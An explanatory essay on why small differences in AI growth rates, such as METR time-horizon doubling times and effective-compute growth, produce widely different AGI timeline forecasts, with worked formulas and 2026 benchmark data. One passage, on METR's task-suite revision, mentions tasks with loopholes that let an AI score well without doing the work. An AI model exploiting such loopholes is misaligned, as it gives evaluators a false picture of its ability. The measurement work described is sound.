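# Why small uncertainties in growth rates produce very different AGI timelines

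## What an AGI timeline forecast is and where growth rates enter it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system at about human level across most cognitive tasks. An AGI timeline forecast is an estimate of when AI will reach that level, or some other stated threshold. It can be a single date or a probability distribution over many dates. Most quantitative forecasts are extrapolations, in which the forecaster picks a measure of AI that has been rising, decides what level of it would amount to AGI, and works out when the measure will reach that level.

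Two people can start from the same assumptions about AI today and forecast AGI years apart. Suppose they accept the same measurement of today's AI and the same definition of AGI, and both think the measure has to double ten times to get from one to the other. If one expects a doubling every four months, that person forecasts AGI in three years and four months. If the other expects a doubling every seven months, the forecast is five years and ten months. The three-month difference in doubling time, repeated over ten doublings, puts the two forecasts two and a half years apart.

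In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of the field for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) considered, for example, when AI agents might carry out week-long projects. From the same data, extending the long-run trend gave the late 2020s, while extending the faster recent trend gave late 2026 or early 2027. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models had reached tasks of about a working week by November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The faster trend therefore gave the more accurate forecast for this milestone.

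### What goes into an extrapolation

An extrapolation requires a quantity's current level, a threshold, and a path of growth from one to the other. Forecasters mostly extrapolate one of three quantities.

An AI's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. The measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, which explains the method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. For most of its hundred-odd tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the task and uses the average time of the successful attempts as the task's length. It then runs an AI on the same tasks, fits a curve showing how the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

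A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the AI works for two hours (it is usually several times faster than a person), or that it can do everything a person does in two hours. The tasks are tidy and self-contained, like those one could give a new hire. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. It succeeded every time on a third of the tasks of roughly that length, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

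The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines scores on many benchmarks, the standard tests of AI, into a single number for general capability. The units are arbitrary and the scale has no maximum. Epoch AI set the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Only differences between models' scores and changes in how fast scores rise over time are informative.

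Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. It measures what goes into AI, whereas the time horizon and the ECI measure how well AI performs. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, estimates the growth of effective compute by multiplying three yearly gains. Each year, hardware delivers about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on computing, and algorithms become about three times as efficient. The product is 11.25, which the report rounds down to ten. All three factors are uncertain, and their errors compound. The report also cites a sixfold gain in algorithmic efficiency, and using that instead of the threefold gain raises the product to 22.5.

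The present level is open to a fair amount of dispute, even though it can be measured now. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times, and found that a systematic error in those times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. The choice of tasks matters more. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-based horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google released about AI use in their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or twenty months of progress at a doubling every four months.

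The growth path is a judgement about the future, even when past growth is well measured. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes a forecast from January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. The long-run doubling time implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Because progress might have sped up, Cotra raised the median guess to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. Within weeks, a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, was measured at about 12 hours, though with a very wide error range.

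### The shapes of growth

"Fast growth" can mean several different things, and a forecaster has to choose one of them.

- Linear growth adds the same amount in every period: 10, 20, 30, 40, 50.
- Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in every period: 10, 20, 40, 80, 160.
- Super-exponential growth has a proportional rate that keeps rising, so that it eventually overtakes every exponential. Growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30%, then 40% gives 100, 110, 132, 172, 240.
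- Hyperbolic growth is super-exponential growth that follows a power law and would reach infinity at a finite date: 10, 12, 15, 20, 30, 60. Each number here is 60 divided by the number of steps left, so at the next step the formula divides by zero.

Only some super-exponential growth has a singularity date, the finite date at which the equation reaches infinity, though people often assume that all of it does. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out that growth rates can keep rising forever, from 10% to 20% to 30% and so on, while the quantity stays finite at every date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects the real quantity to become infinite; they expect the equation to stop fitting before that date.

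Exponential and hyperbolic growth are also hard to tell apart early on. An exponential that starts at 10 and grows by 25% a step reaches 19.5 after three steps, while the hyperbolic series reaches 20. Two steps later, the exponential is at about 30 and the hyperbolic series is at 60.

The growth rate is the proportional increase per unit of time, so a rise from 40 to 50 in a year is a growth rate of 25% a year. The doubling time is how long a quantity takes to double. Under exponential growth, both are constant, and we can calculate either from the other. A quantity that doubles every seven months grows by a factor of about 3.3 a year, and one that doubles every four months grows by a factor of 8. The doubling time lengthens under linear growth and shrinks under hyperbolic growth. In the hyperbolic series above, the climb from 10 to 20 takes three steps and the climb from 30 to 60 takes one.

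Charts of AI progress often use a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances stand for equal multiples, so 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced. Exponential growth appears as a straight line, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. Linear growth flattens out and super-exponential growth curves upward, which makes it easier to see whether a trend is speeding up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) takes the logarithm of the time horizon for much the same reason, then compares eight possible curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola. Several fitted well enough that Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate.

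### Linear on one scale, exponential on another

Whether progress is exponential depends partly on the measure. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen roughly linearly. Elo is a logarithmic scale of playing strength, where a player with twice another's strength has two-to-one odds of winning. A linear rise in Elo is therefore an exponential rise in strength, so the programs' strength has grown roughly exponentially.

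On the usual Elo scale, a gain of 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten. Suppose a program starts level with a fixed opponent and gains 400 points in each period. The same progress is linear when measured by its rating (2,000, 2,400, 2,800, 3,200) and exponential when measured by its odds against that opponent (1, 10, 100, 1,000). Ord concludes that it is unclear which measure is better for chess, and that overall measures of AI progress have the same problem.

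The two best-known charts of AI capability have different shapes. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen in a straight line, by about 14 points a year, since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) appeared. METR's chart shows time horizons growing exponentially or faster over the same period. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that the two charts are essentially the same picture with a transformed vertical axis, and the data support this reasonably well. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year is 2.8 doublings a year, or one about every four months.

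Lewis goes further and doubts that either axis measures capability itself. If hours of time horizon were the true unit of capability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6, from about five hours to about twelve, would be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5, which seems absurd. A weakness of the ECI is that the spacing of its points depends on an assumption about the shape of the curve that links capability to test scores. For effective compute, Genewein and colleagues note that exponential growth could bring linear growth in capability, exponential growth, or something in between.

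The choice of measure affects the forecast date less than one might expect, provided the forecaster converts the threshold too. A threshold 28 ECI points above today's best model is two years away at 14 points a year. The same threshold expressed as 5.6 doublings of the time horizon is also two years away at 2.8 doublings a year. The measure does matter when a forecaster picks a simple curve to extend, because a straight line through hours gives a very different forecast from a straight line through the logarithm of hours.

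The date of a singularity depends less on the choice of measure than other features of a curve do, because when a quantity reaches infinity, so does its logarithm. But the date carries over only between measures that have no ceiling. Ord compares the average time a system runs between failures with the percentage of answers it gets right. If the time between failures goes to infinity, the percentage only reaches 100. Ord thinks METR's time horizon is somewhat like the time between failures, in that an infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test. Such a system might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

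### Where forecasters put the threshold

The usual definitions of AGI aren't stated in hours or ECI points, so a forecaster has to translate them into those units. The definitions also differ. Sarma and colleagues define AGI as a system that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Genewein and colleagues define it as a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Some forecasting models use a stricter definition, AI that matches the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task. Others forecast "transformative" AI, which is defined by its effects rather than its abilities and must change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

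The choice of milestone can move the date by decades. Sarma and colleagues report a 2023 survey in which AI researchers estimated when machines would outperform humans at every task, a milestone called high-level machine intelligence. The median respondent gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2047. For the full automation of labour, the equivalent date was 2116, 69 years later. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the economic deployment that full automation requires, and partly to the wording of the questions, which affects survey answers considerably. In early 2026 the median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus was about 2033, but its criteria for AGI are less demanding than many definitions.

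Forecasters may also have different stages in mind. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 usually means the first system with the required ability, which may run only inside the company that built it. An economist who sees no major effect on jobs before 2045 is describing what happens after wide adoption. Sarma and colleagues observe that both could be right. These differences in meaning are unrelated to growth rates, so they have to be accounted for before one can tell how much of a disagreement the growth rate explains. Some disagreement would remain even then, since Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training and the same data often reach very different conclusions even when they share a definition.

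### The claim from Google DeepMind

Genewein and colleagues argue that AI progress is already hard to predict, and that exponential or hyperbolic growth makes the margins of uncertainty expand so quickly that "the mean or median prediction may not be very informative for decision-making". The mean is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability, and the median is the outcome with even odds on either side.

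AI can speed up research, but research problems get harder as the easy ones run out. The long-run growth rate depends on the difference between these two effects, which is hard to measure when it is small compared with the effects themselves. Suppose one effect adds 30% a year, the other takes away 25%, and researchers know each to within one percentage point. Net growth could then be anywhere from 3% to 7% a year, which means doubling could take anywhere from about 23 years to about ten.

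An uncertain growth rate makes it uncertain both how far AI will have come by a given date and when it will reach a given level, but these two uncertainties behave differently. DeepMind estimates that effective compute grows tenfold a year, or by a factor of ten billion over a decade. If the true figure is eightfold, compute grows by a factor of only about 1.1 billion in that decade, so the forecast of the level is about nine times too high. The ten-billion-fold increase arrives about thirteen months late.

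## How an error in an exponential growth rate becomes an error in the date

If growth is exponential, three numbers fix the date: the present level L, the threshold H and the doubling time D. After a time t, the quantity has doubled t/D times and stands at L × 2^(t/D). Setting that equal to H and solving for t gives the waiting time T:

T = D × log₂(H / L)

The number of doublings needed to reach the threshold is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the threshold to the present level. A threshold 1,024 times the present level is ten doublings away (2¹⁰ = 1,024), so the wait is ten doubling times. A threshold 50 times the present level is 5.6 doublings away.

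A percentage error in D becomes the same percentage error in T, since D multiplies everything else in the formula. Suppose the true doubling time is 131 days and a forecaster's estimate is 10% too long. Each doubling then adds 13 days of error, so the same 10% error makes the forecast date 26 days late if the threshold is two doublings away and almost nine months late if it is twenty doublings away.

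When growth is expressed in doublings per year rather than as a doubling time, the wait is the number of doublings needed divided by the rate, so equal errors above and below the true rate shift the date by different amounts. Ten doublings at 2.5 a year take four years. If the true rate is 20% lower, they take five years, which is a year longer. If it is 20% higher, they take three years and four months, which is eight months shorter. This asymmetry matters when averaging over several possible rates.

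### Ten doublings at three rates

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gives doubling times of 89, 131 and 196 days for AI time horizons, depending on how far back the trend line starts. The table shows the formula's result for each.

| Doubling time | Wait for 2 doublings | Wait for 10 doublings | Wait for 20 doublings | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 6 months | 2.4 years | 4.9 years | about 1.5 million times |
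| 131 days | 9 months | 3.6 years | 7.2 years | about 16,000 times |
| 196 days | 13 months | 5.4 years | 10.7 years | about 640 times |

The slowest rate takes 2.2 times as long as the fastest to reach the ten-doubling threshold, but after five years the fastest rate gives a level more than two thousand times as high as the slowest. Both gaps come from the same disagreement about D. The waiting time is D times a fixed number of doublings, so it grows in proportion to D, whereas D affects the level through the exponent. Five years contain 20.5 doublings at the fastest rate and only 9.3 at the slowest, and each of the 11 extra doublings doubles the ratio between the levels. After ten years, the levels differ by a factor of more than five million, while the ratio between the waiting times is still 2.2 for any threshold.

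Genewein and colleagues warn that margins of uncertainty expand very fast. Under constant exponential growth, this is true of the level reached by a given date, but the margin in years on when a given level is reached grows only in proportion to the wait. It is therefore much harder to predict how capable AI will be in five years than when it will be a thousand times further along, even though a forecaster would use the same trend line for both.

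By November 2026, the best models had reached a horizon of 40 hours, or one working week. A month-long task (167 working hours) is two doublings from there, and a year-long task (2,000 hours) is 5.6. Ten doublings lead to about 41,000 hours, or some twenty years of one person's work. It isn't obvious what a horizon of that length would mean. METR (2026) points out that its tasks are all self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months involve working with others. An AI with a three-year horizon might be able to do a person's job for three years with no supervision, or only with the usual feedback from a manager. METR has no tasks that would show which. A forecaster who uses such a threshold is therefore unsure about H as well as D.

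### When the starting level or the threshold is wrong

An error in H or L, by contrast, shifts the date by an amount that doesn't depend on how far away the threshold is. If the true present level is F times the measured one, the number of doublings left changes by log₂ F and the wait changes by D × log₂ F. A tenfold error is 3.3 doublings, which take about 14 months at 131 days per doubling, 10 months at 89 days and 21 months at 196 days. Setting the threshold ten times too high or too low shifts the date by the same amount.

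Errors of this size do occur. Cotra gives the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon as 5.3 to 66 hours. That is a factor of about 12, or 16 months of progress at 131 days per doubling. Since May 2026, METR has warned that its task suite cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Smaller corrections hardly change the date. When METR (2026) fixed a mistake in its statistical model, its horizon estimates for recent AI systems fell by up to 20%, or about six weeks of progress.

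METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) illustrates the difference between a gap in level and a gap in rate. As of March 2025, AI's time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer through its screen than for software or reasoning problems. But the horizons were doubling at similar rates, so METR put computer use only about two years behind. The formula gives a similar lag, since a horizon 50 times shorter is 5.6 doublings behind, which take 23 months at four months each.

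Tesla's self-driving system was doubling its horizon about every 20 months, while models were doubling theirs about every three months on problems modelled on a US mathematics contest. Ten doublings take nearly 17 years at Tesla's rate and two and a half years at the mathematics rate. METR warns that results for any single benchmark are noisy, and it used an entirely different method for the driving data, so I'd treat these durations as illustrations of the arithmetic rather than forecasts.

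A level error of a factor F shifts the date by D × log₂ F, where D is the doubling time. A proportional error e in the doubling time shifts it by e × D for every doubling left, so the rate error becomes the larger of the two once the threshold is more than log₂ F / e doublings away. A tenfold level error outweighs a 10% error in the doubling time until the threshold is 33 doublings away, but it outweighs a 50% error only up to about seven. In the reanalysis by ErnestScribbler, a systematic error could shift the level by a factor of 2.3, while doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. With those figures, the level error matters more for any threshold less than about 12 doublings away.

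The comparison assumes that the level error is the same for every model. On a logarithmic chart, raising all the points by the same multiple moves the line up without changing its slope, so the doubling time stays the same. An error that differs between old and new models does change the slope, as happened when METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026. The horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, so the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. Taken alone, the rise in GPT-5's horizon brings a future threshold forward by 83 days, while the shorter doubling time brings a threshold ten doublings away forward by more than eleven months.

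### Combining the growth rates of several components

The components of effective compute multiply together, so their doublings per year add up. The yearly growth factor of 11.25 from Genewein and colleagues equals 3.5 doublings, with 0.6 from hardware, 1.3 from investment and 1.6 from algorithms.

A ten-billionfold increase is 33.2 doublings, so it takes 9.5 years at that rate. If algorithms improve sixfold a year instead of threefold, that adds one doubling a year, and the same increase takes 7.4 years. A twofold disagreement about one of the three components is therefore enough to move the date by about two years.

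The combined effect of the errors depends on whether they tend to go in the same direction. Suppose each of the three yearly factors could be 20% higher than the estimate, or lower by the same ratio. A ten-billionfold increase would take 7.8 years if all three are higher and 12.3 years if all three are lower. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the typical range is 8.4 to 10.9 years. They probably aren't independent, because a boom in AI, for instance, would bring both more money for hardware and more people working on algorithms.

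A component can also stop growing. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that investment may not keep growing by a factor of 2.5 a year for much longer. If investment stopped growing, hardware and algorithms would still give a factor of 4.5 a year, but the ten-billionfold increase would take more than 15 years.

The choice of rate matters just as much for the same report's figures on the cost of running AI. Its conservative figure is a fourfold fall in computing cost each year, which would bring a $1 billion workload down to just under $1,000 in ten years. It also cites studies of the prices that AI companies charge for a fixed level of benchmark performance. One found that prices fell five- to tenfold a year, and another found a thirteenfold yearly fall. A millionfold fall takes ten years at the conservative rate, six years at tenfold and 5.4 years at thirteenfold. The price studies cover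 only the period since 2023. Some of the fall also comes from competition between sellers, and competition can't lower prices indefinitely.

### Estimating a trend from a short record

A forecaster estimates the doubling time from past data, and the amount of data limits how accurate the estimate can be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how this limit affects forecasts of technology costs, which often fall exponentially.

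In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a constant trend plus a random shock. The shocks are permanent: after a bad year, the cost carries on from its new, higher level instead of returning to the old line. The forecaster averages the past yearly changes to estimate the trend and extends it. The expected squared error of the forecast is then:

Ξ(τ) = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

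Here τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past yearly changes in the data. Ξ is the squared error divided by the estimated variance of the technology's yearly shocks.

- The term τ comes from future shocks. Each year adds another one, so this part of the error would remain even if the forecaster knew the trend perfectly.
- The term τ²/m comes from the error in the estimated trend. An average of m noisy changes misses the true trend by a typical amount proportional to 1/√m. The forecast repeats that miss in each of the τ years, and squaring the total gives τ²/m.
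- The factor (m − 1)/(m − 3) appears because the forecaster has to estimate the volatility from the same data. It equals 2 when m is 5, and is close to 1 for long records.

The typical size of the error is the square root of Ξ. If random shocks were the only source of error, it would grow with the square root of the time ahead, so the typical error of a 20-year forecast would be about 4.5 times that of a one-year forecast. When the trend is estimated from five yearly changes, the ratio is about nine. The two sources of error are equal when the forecast extends as far into the future as the data extend into the past (τ = m). For longer forecasts, the error in the trend is the larger of the two.

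Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies whose costs had clearly been falling, including transistors, solar modules, DNA sequencing and many industrial chemicals. For each past date, they fitted a trend to the most recent six years of data available then and compared its forecasts with what happened. This gave 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it predicts. This seems to be because shocks are correlated over time, so a good year tends to follow a good year. A version of the model that allows for this fits well.

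Their forecast for solar modules used 33 years of data, during which costs fell by about 10% a year. Seventeen more years at that rate would cut the cost by more than 80%, but the model still gave about a 5% chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

Farmer and Lafond also found that faster-improving technologies were more volatile, nearly in proportion to their speed. On their fitted line, a typical yearly shock was worth about 1.2 years of progress for a technology improving by 5% a year, and about 0.8 years for one improving ten times as fast. Fast growth therefore did little to make dates more accurate. They knew of no prior reason to expect this pattern, and only a handful of their technologies improved anywhere near as fast as AI.

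Changing the method of extrapolation doesn't help much either. A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), tested forecasts based on a product's cumulative production instead of on time. In the vast majority of cases, the two methods were wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount. Agreement between two extrapolations of the same history is therefore only weak evidence for the date they give.

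AI capability may not behave like the cost of transistors, but τ/m, the ratio of the forecast horizon to the years of data, is a useful check on any trend forecast. The 89-day doubling time rests on two years of models. In a five-year forecast from two years of data, error in the estimated trend contributes two and a half times as much to the squared error as future shocks do. With seven years of data, it contributes about 0.7 times as much. Farmer and Lafond found that longer records gave better forecasts, up to the 16 years they could test well. That would favour the 196-day doubling time, which uses data since 2019. But their result depends on the underlying trend staying roughly constant, and AI has recently improved faster than its long-run trend.

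### How far steep growth protects a date

Dates may be less fragile than this suggests. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, argued that the steepness of the trend makes forecasts fairly robust, even to large measurement errors. If the horizons were wrong by a factor of ten, the arrival date would change by only about two years, because a factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, which take 23 months at seven months each. METR later added that the estimated doubling time is about the same whether GPT-2's horizon in 2019 was half a second or three seconds, because horizons have since grown by several orders of magnitude.

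The objection is right about near thresholds. Going from a working week to a month takes two doublings, and the fastest and slowest rates in the table give dates only seven months apart. The objection is also right when forecasters know the rate well and can expect it to last. Then most of the remaining uncertainty is about the level and the threshold, and each factor of ten in either one shifts the date by only 3.3 doubling times.

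For distant thresholds, an error in the growth rate matters much more than an error in the starting level. If the threshold is twenty doublings away, the fastest and slowest rates give dates nearly six years apart. To cause an error that large at 131 days per doubling, the starting level would have to be wrong by a factor of about 80,000. In the 2025 post, when METR fitted the trend only to models from 2024 and 2025, the forecast date for month-long tasks moved about two and a half years earlier, which is more than the effect of a tenfold measurement error.

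Later results also count against the longer doubling time. In March 2025, the best model METR had measured, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour. A horizon of a working week was 5.3 doublings away, which would have taken until April 2028 at seven months per doubling. The best models reached it about 17 months sooner, which implies a doubling time of just under four months. An error in the starting level could explain this only if Claude 3.7 Sonnet's true horizon had been about five and a half hours. METR had estimated the trend at between one and four doublings a year, and the outcome was within that range. But at those rates, a threshold ten doublings away could take anywhere from two and a half to ten years to reach.

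The objection also depends on the doubling time staying constant. If it changes, the wait is the sum of the remaining doubling times. Suppose the next doubling takes 131 days and each later one is 10% shorter than the one before. Ten doublings then take 2.3 years. If each is 10% longer instead, they take 5.7 years, so a forecaster who knew today's doubling time exactly could still be unsure of the date by more than three years.

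There are reasons to expect the doubling time to change in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data without assuming that each doubling of task length adds the same difficulty for an AI. It found that difficulty barely increased between two and 30 minutes, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A doubling time estimated partly from this easier range may be too short for longer tasks.

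METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI is speeding up AI research. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities are advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI.) A wait of 3.6 years at the earlier rate would shrink to 1.8 years at twice the rate, or to between 1.2 and 2.8 years across the interval. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

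## How precisely the growth rate of AI capability is known

METR's January 2026 doubling times range from 89 to 196 days. A forecaster can defend any of them because they mostly come from the same test results.

### From test results to a doubling time

METR runs each AI six times on every task. The curve it fits to the results is a logistic one:

P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

P is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and h is the AI's time horizon. When a task is as long as the horizon, t / h is 1 and P is 50%. The exponent β sets how quickly P falls as tasks get longer. METR gets its 80% horizons from the same curve. Setting P to 0.8 gives (t / h)^β = 1/4, so if β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

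METR averages people's times on a task using the geometric mean, so that one very slow attempt doesn't dominate. But it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in the January suite that take eight hours or more, and it used estimates for the rest. The newest models can do most of the shorter tasks, so their horizons depend heavily on these long ones, and the most recent part of the trend therefore has the weakest data.

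METR estimates the trend from models that set a record at release, fitting a straight line to the logarithm of their horizons. The slope of the line is the number of doublings per day. To see how far chance could have moved the slope, METR repeatedly draws new random samples of the tasks and runs, then measures how much the slope varies.

### The effects of period, tasks and chance

Time Horizon 1.1 replaced METR's original task suite with a larger one. The table gives the doubling times from both suites, with METR's interval in brackets where it published one.

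| Models included | Original suite | January 2026 suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The period makes the biggest difference. With the January suite, dropping the models from before 2024 cuts the doubling time by more than half. Changing the tasks while keeping the period the same cuts it by about a fifth. Chance is worth about as much again, since the interval for the 131-day figure runs from 18% below it to 23% above. (The two figures since 2019 agree partly because METR didn't retest GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and carried their old results over.)

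The intervals in the table don't include uncertainty about which period to fit. If AI progress sped up around 2024, including older models makes the current rate look too slow, but if it didn't, excluding them discards most of the evidence and makes the slope depend on a few recent releases. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. Five months later, METR's fit to the models since 2024, still on the original tasks, gave 109 days, shorter than the figure for either year. With so few record-setting models, a couple of new releases or a different way of fitting the trend can shift the estimate that much.

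When METR changed the suite, it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. Most of the removed or revised tasks had confusing instructions, faulty scoring, or loopholes that let an AI score well without doing the work. Because METR has no strict rule for choosing tasks, it thinks the new ones probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. If so, 165 days and 131 days are both reasonable measurements of slightly different things. METR changed its testing software at the same time, but that had less effect. On the original tasks, the new software raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon from 122 minutes to 164 and lowered OpenAI o3's from 94 to 78.

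The 131-day figure is barely inside the old interval of 129 to 211 days. That interval allows for a completely new set of tasks, but 155 of the 228 tasks in the January suite were already in the old one, so the result is less reassuring than it would be if all the tasks were new.

Errors in the human times seem to matter less for the trend. ErnestScribbler found that counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raises the horizons by 28–47% but hardly changes the doubling time. METR may also have given its harder tasks to stronger professionals, though this is untested. If it did, the recorded times for long tasks are too short, so its estimates of recent models' horizons would be too low and the true doubling time would be shorter than its figure.

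### The November 2026 update

In November, METR added much longer tasks to its suite, along with some open-ended ones. Kinniment and colleagues found that the exponential trend was continuing, with a doubling about every 3.6 months (110 days), according to Faisal. This is roughly midway between the two faster rates from January. On this evidence, the 196-day rate no longer describes current progress on software tasks. Estimates still range from about three months to a little over four, a difference that matters over ten doublings.

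The longer tasks let METR measure time horizons beyond 16 hours, where its previous suite became unreliable, but most of the human completion times in the new suite are estimates. If the error in those estimates grows with task length, it would distort the measured growth trend, and METR has few timed attempts to check the estimates against.

Work that depends on judgment is harder still to put on a trend line. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newer models show signs of improvement on evaluation design. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", in METR's terms, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

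Those two grades show that models improved, but they can't give a doubling time, because nobody knows how far apart the grades are or how far models still are from human-level judgment. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. A forecaster who thinks AGI depends on research judgment therefore has no measured growth rate for it.

The number of hours a task takes may also stop being a good measure of its difficulty. Cotra points out that one person has to do a typical one-hour task, such as fixing a failing test, from start to finish, whereas a team can split a month-long project into parts. Few year-long projects are indivisible in the way that an hour of debugging is. If AI agents can split up long projects too, an AI that reliably does 80-hour tasks might be able to make progress on projects of almost any size.

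A colleague of Cotra's suggested measuring how long a large team would need for a task instead of how long one person would need. For tasks of up to about 20 hours, the two measures have given similar results. For longer tasks they could diverge quickly, and Cotra expects the one-person horizon would then grow super-exponentially, even if AI were improving at indivisible work no faster than before. Cotra doubts that projects can be split perfectly, since breaking a six-month project into clean enough pieces might itself take two months.

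### A forecast that leaned towards the slower rate

Cotra's forecast for 2026, made in mid-January before METR changed its suite, illustrates the choice between these rates. The record was then five hours, set by a model from late November 2025. Extending it to the end of 2026 gives about 20 hours at the long-run rate of 196 days per doubling, about 26 at the rate since 2023 (then 165 days), and more than 60 at the rate since 2024 (then 109 days). Cotra's median of 24 hours was slightly above the long-run trend, and even the 80th percentile, 40 hours, was well below what the fastest rate implied.

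By February, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, which made the median forecast look too low. That estimate was weak evidence about the growth rate, because the bottom of its interval, 5.3 hours, equals METR's revised estimate for the previous record holder. Cotra relied more on the task results. The suite had 19 software tasks estimated to take more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. Cotra now guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

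By November, the best models had reached about 40 hours. That equals Cotra's original 80th percentile with six weeks of the year left, so the January forecast was too slow. The March guess of 100 hours by the end of December would have needed a doubling about every 93 days since the five-hour record. The actual pace was about one every four months, so that guess looks too fast unless there is another large jump in December. The comparison is rough because the new suite uses mostly estimated human times. The first forecast mainly used the long-run rate and the second used a rate close to the fastest available, and the result so far is in between.

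### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

A doubling time fully describes growth only if the growth is exponential. When METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025, it found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. The shape was less clear by April 2026, when Epoch AI tested eight curves on four measures of capability to see whether progress had sped up.

The first two measures were the ECI and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. The third combined results from several mathematics benchmarks, including FrontierMath and problems modelled on a US contest. To put benchmarks of different difficulty on one scale, Epoch AI estimated an ability score for each model and a difficulty score for each question, so that the gap between the two predicts whether the model answers correctly. Epoch AI built the fourth measure similarly from WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark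 that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no external tools.

In the formulas below, y is the score and t is the time in years. The other letters are constants to fit.

| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | Constant, with a different level and pace for reasoning models |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or a line with one bend | Constant, or constant with one change |
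| Log-augmented linear | a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at t₀ |

For the time horizon, y is a logarithm, so a straight line in the table means that the horizon in hours grows exponentially. The "exponential" curve means that the growth rate itself also grows exponentially.

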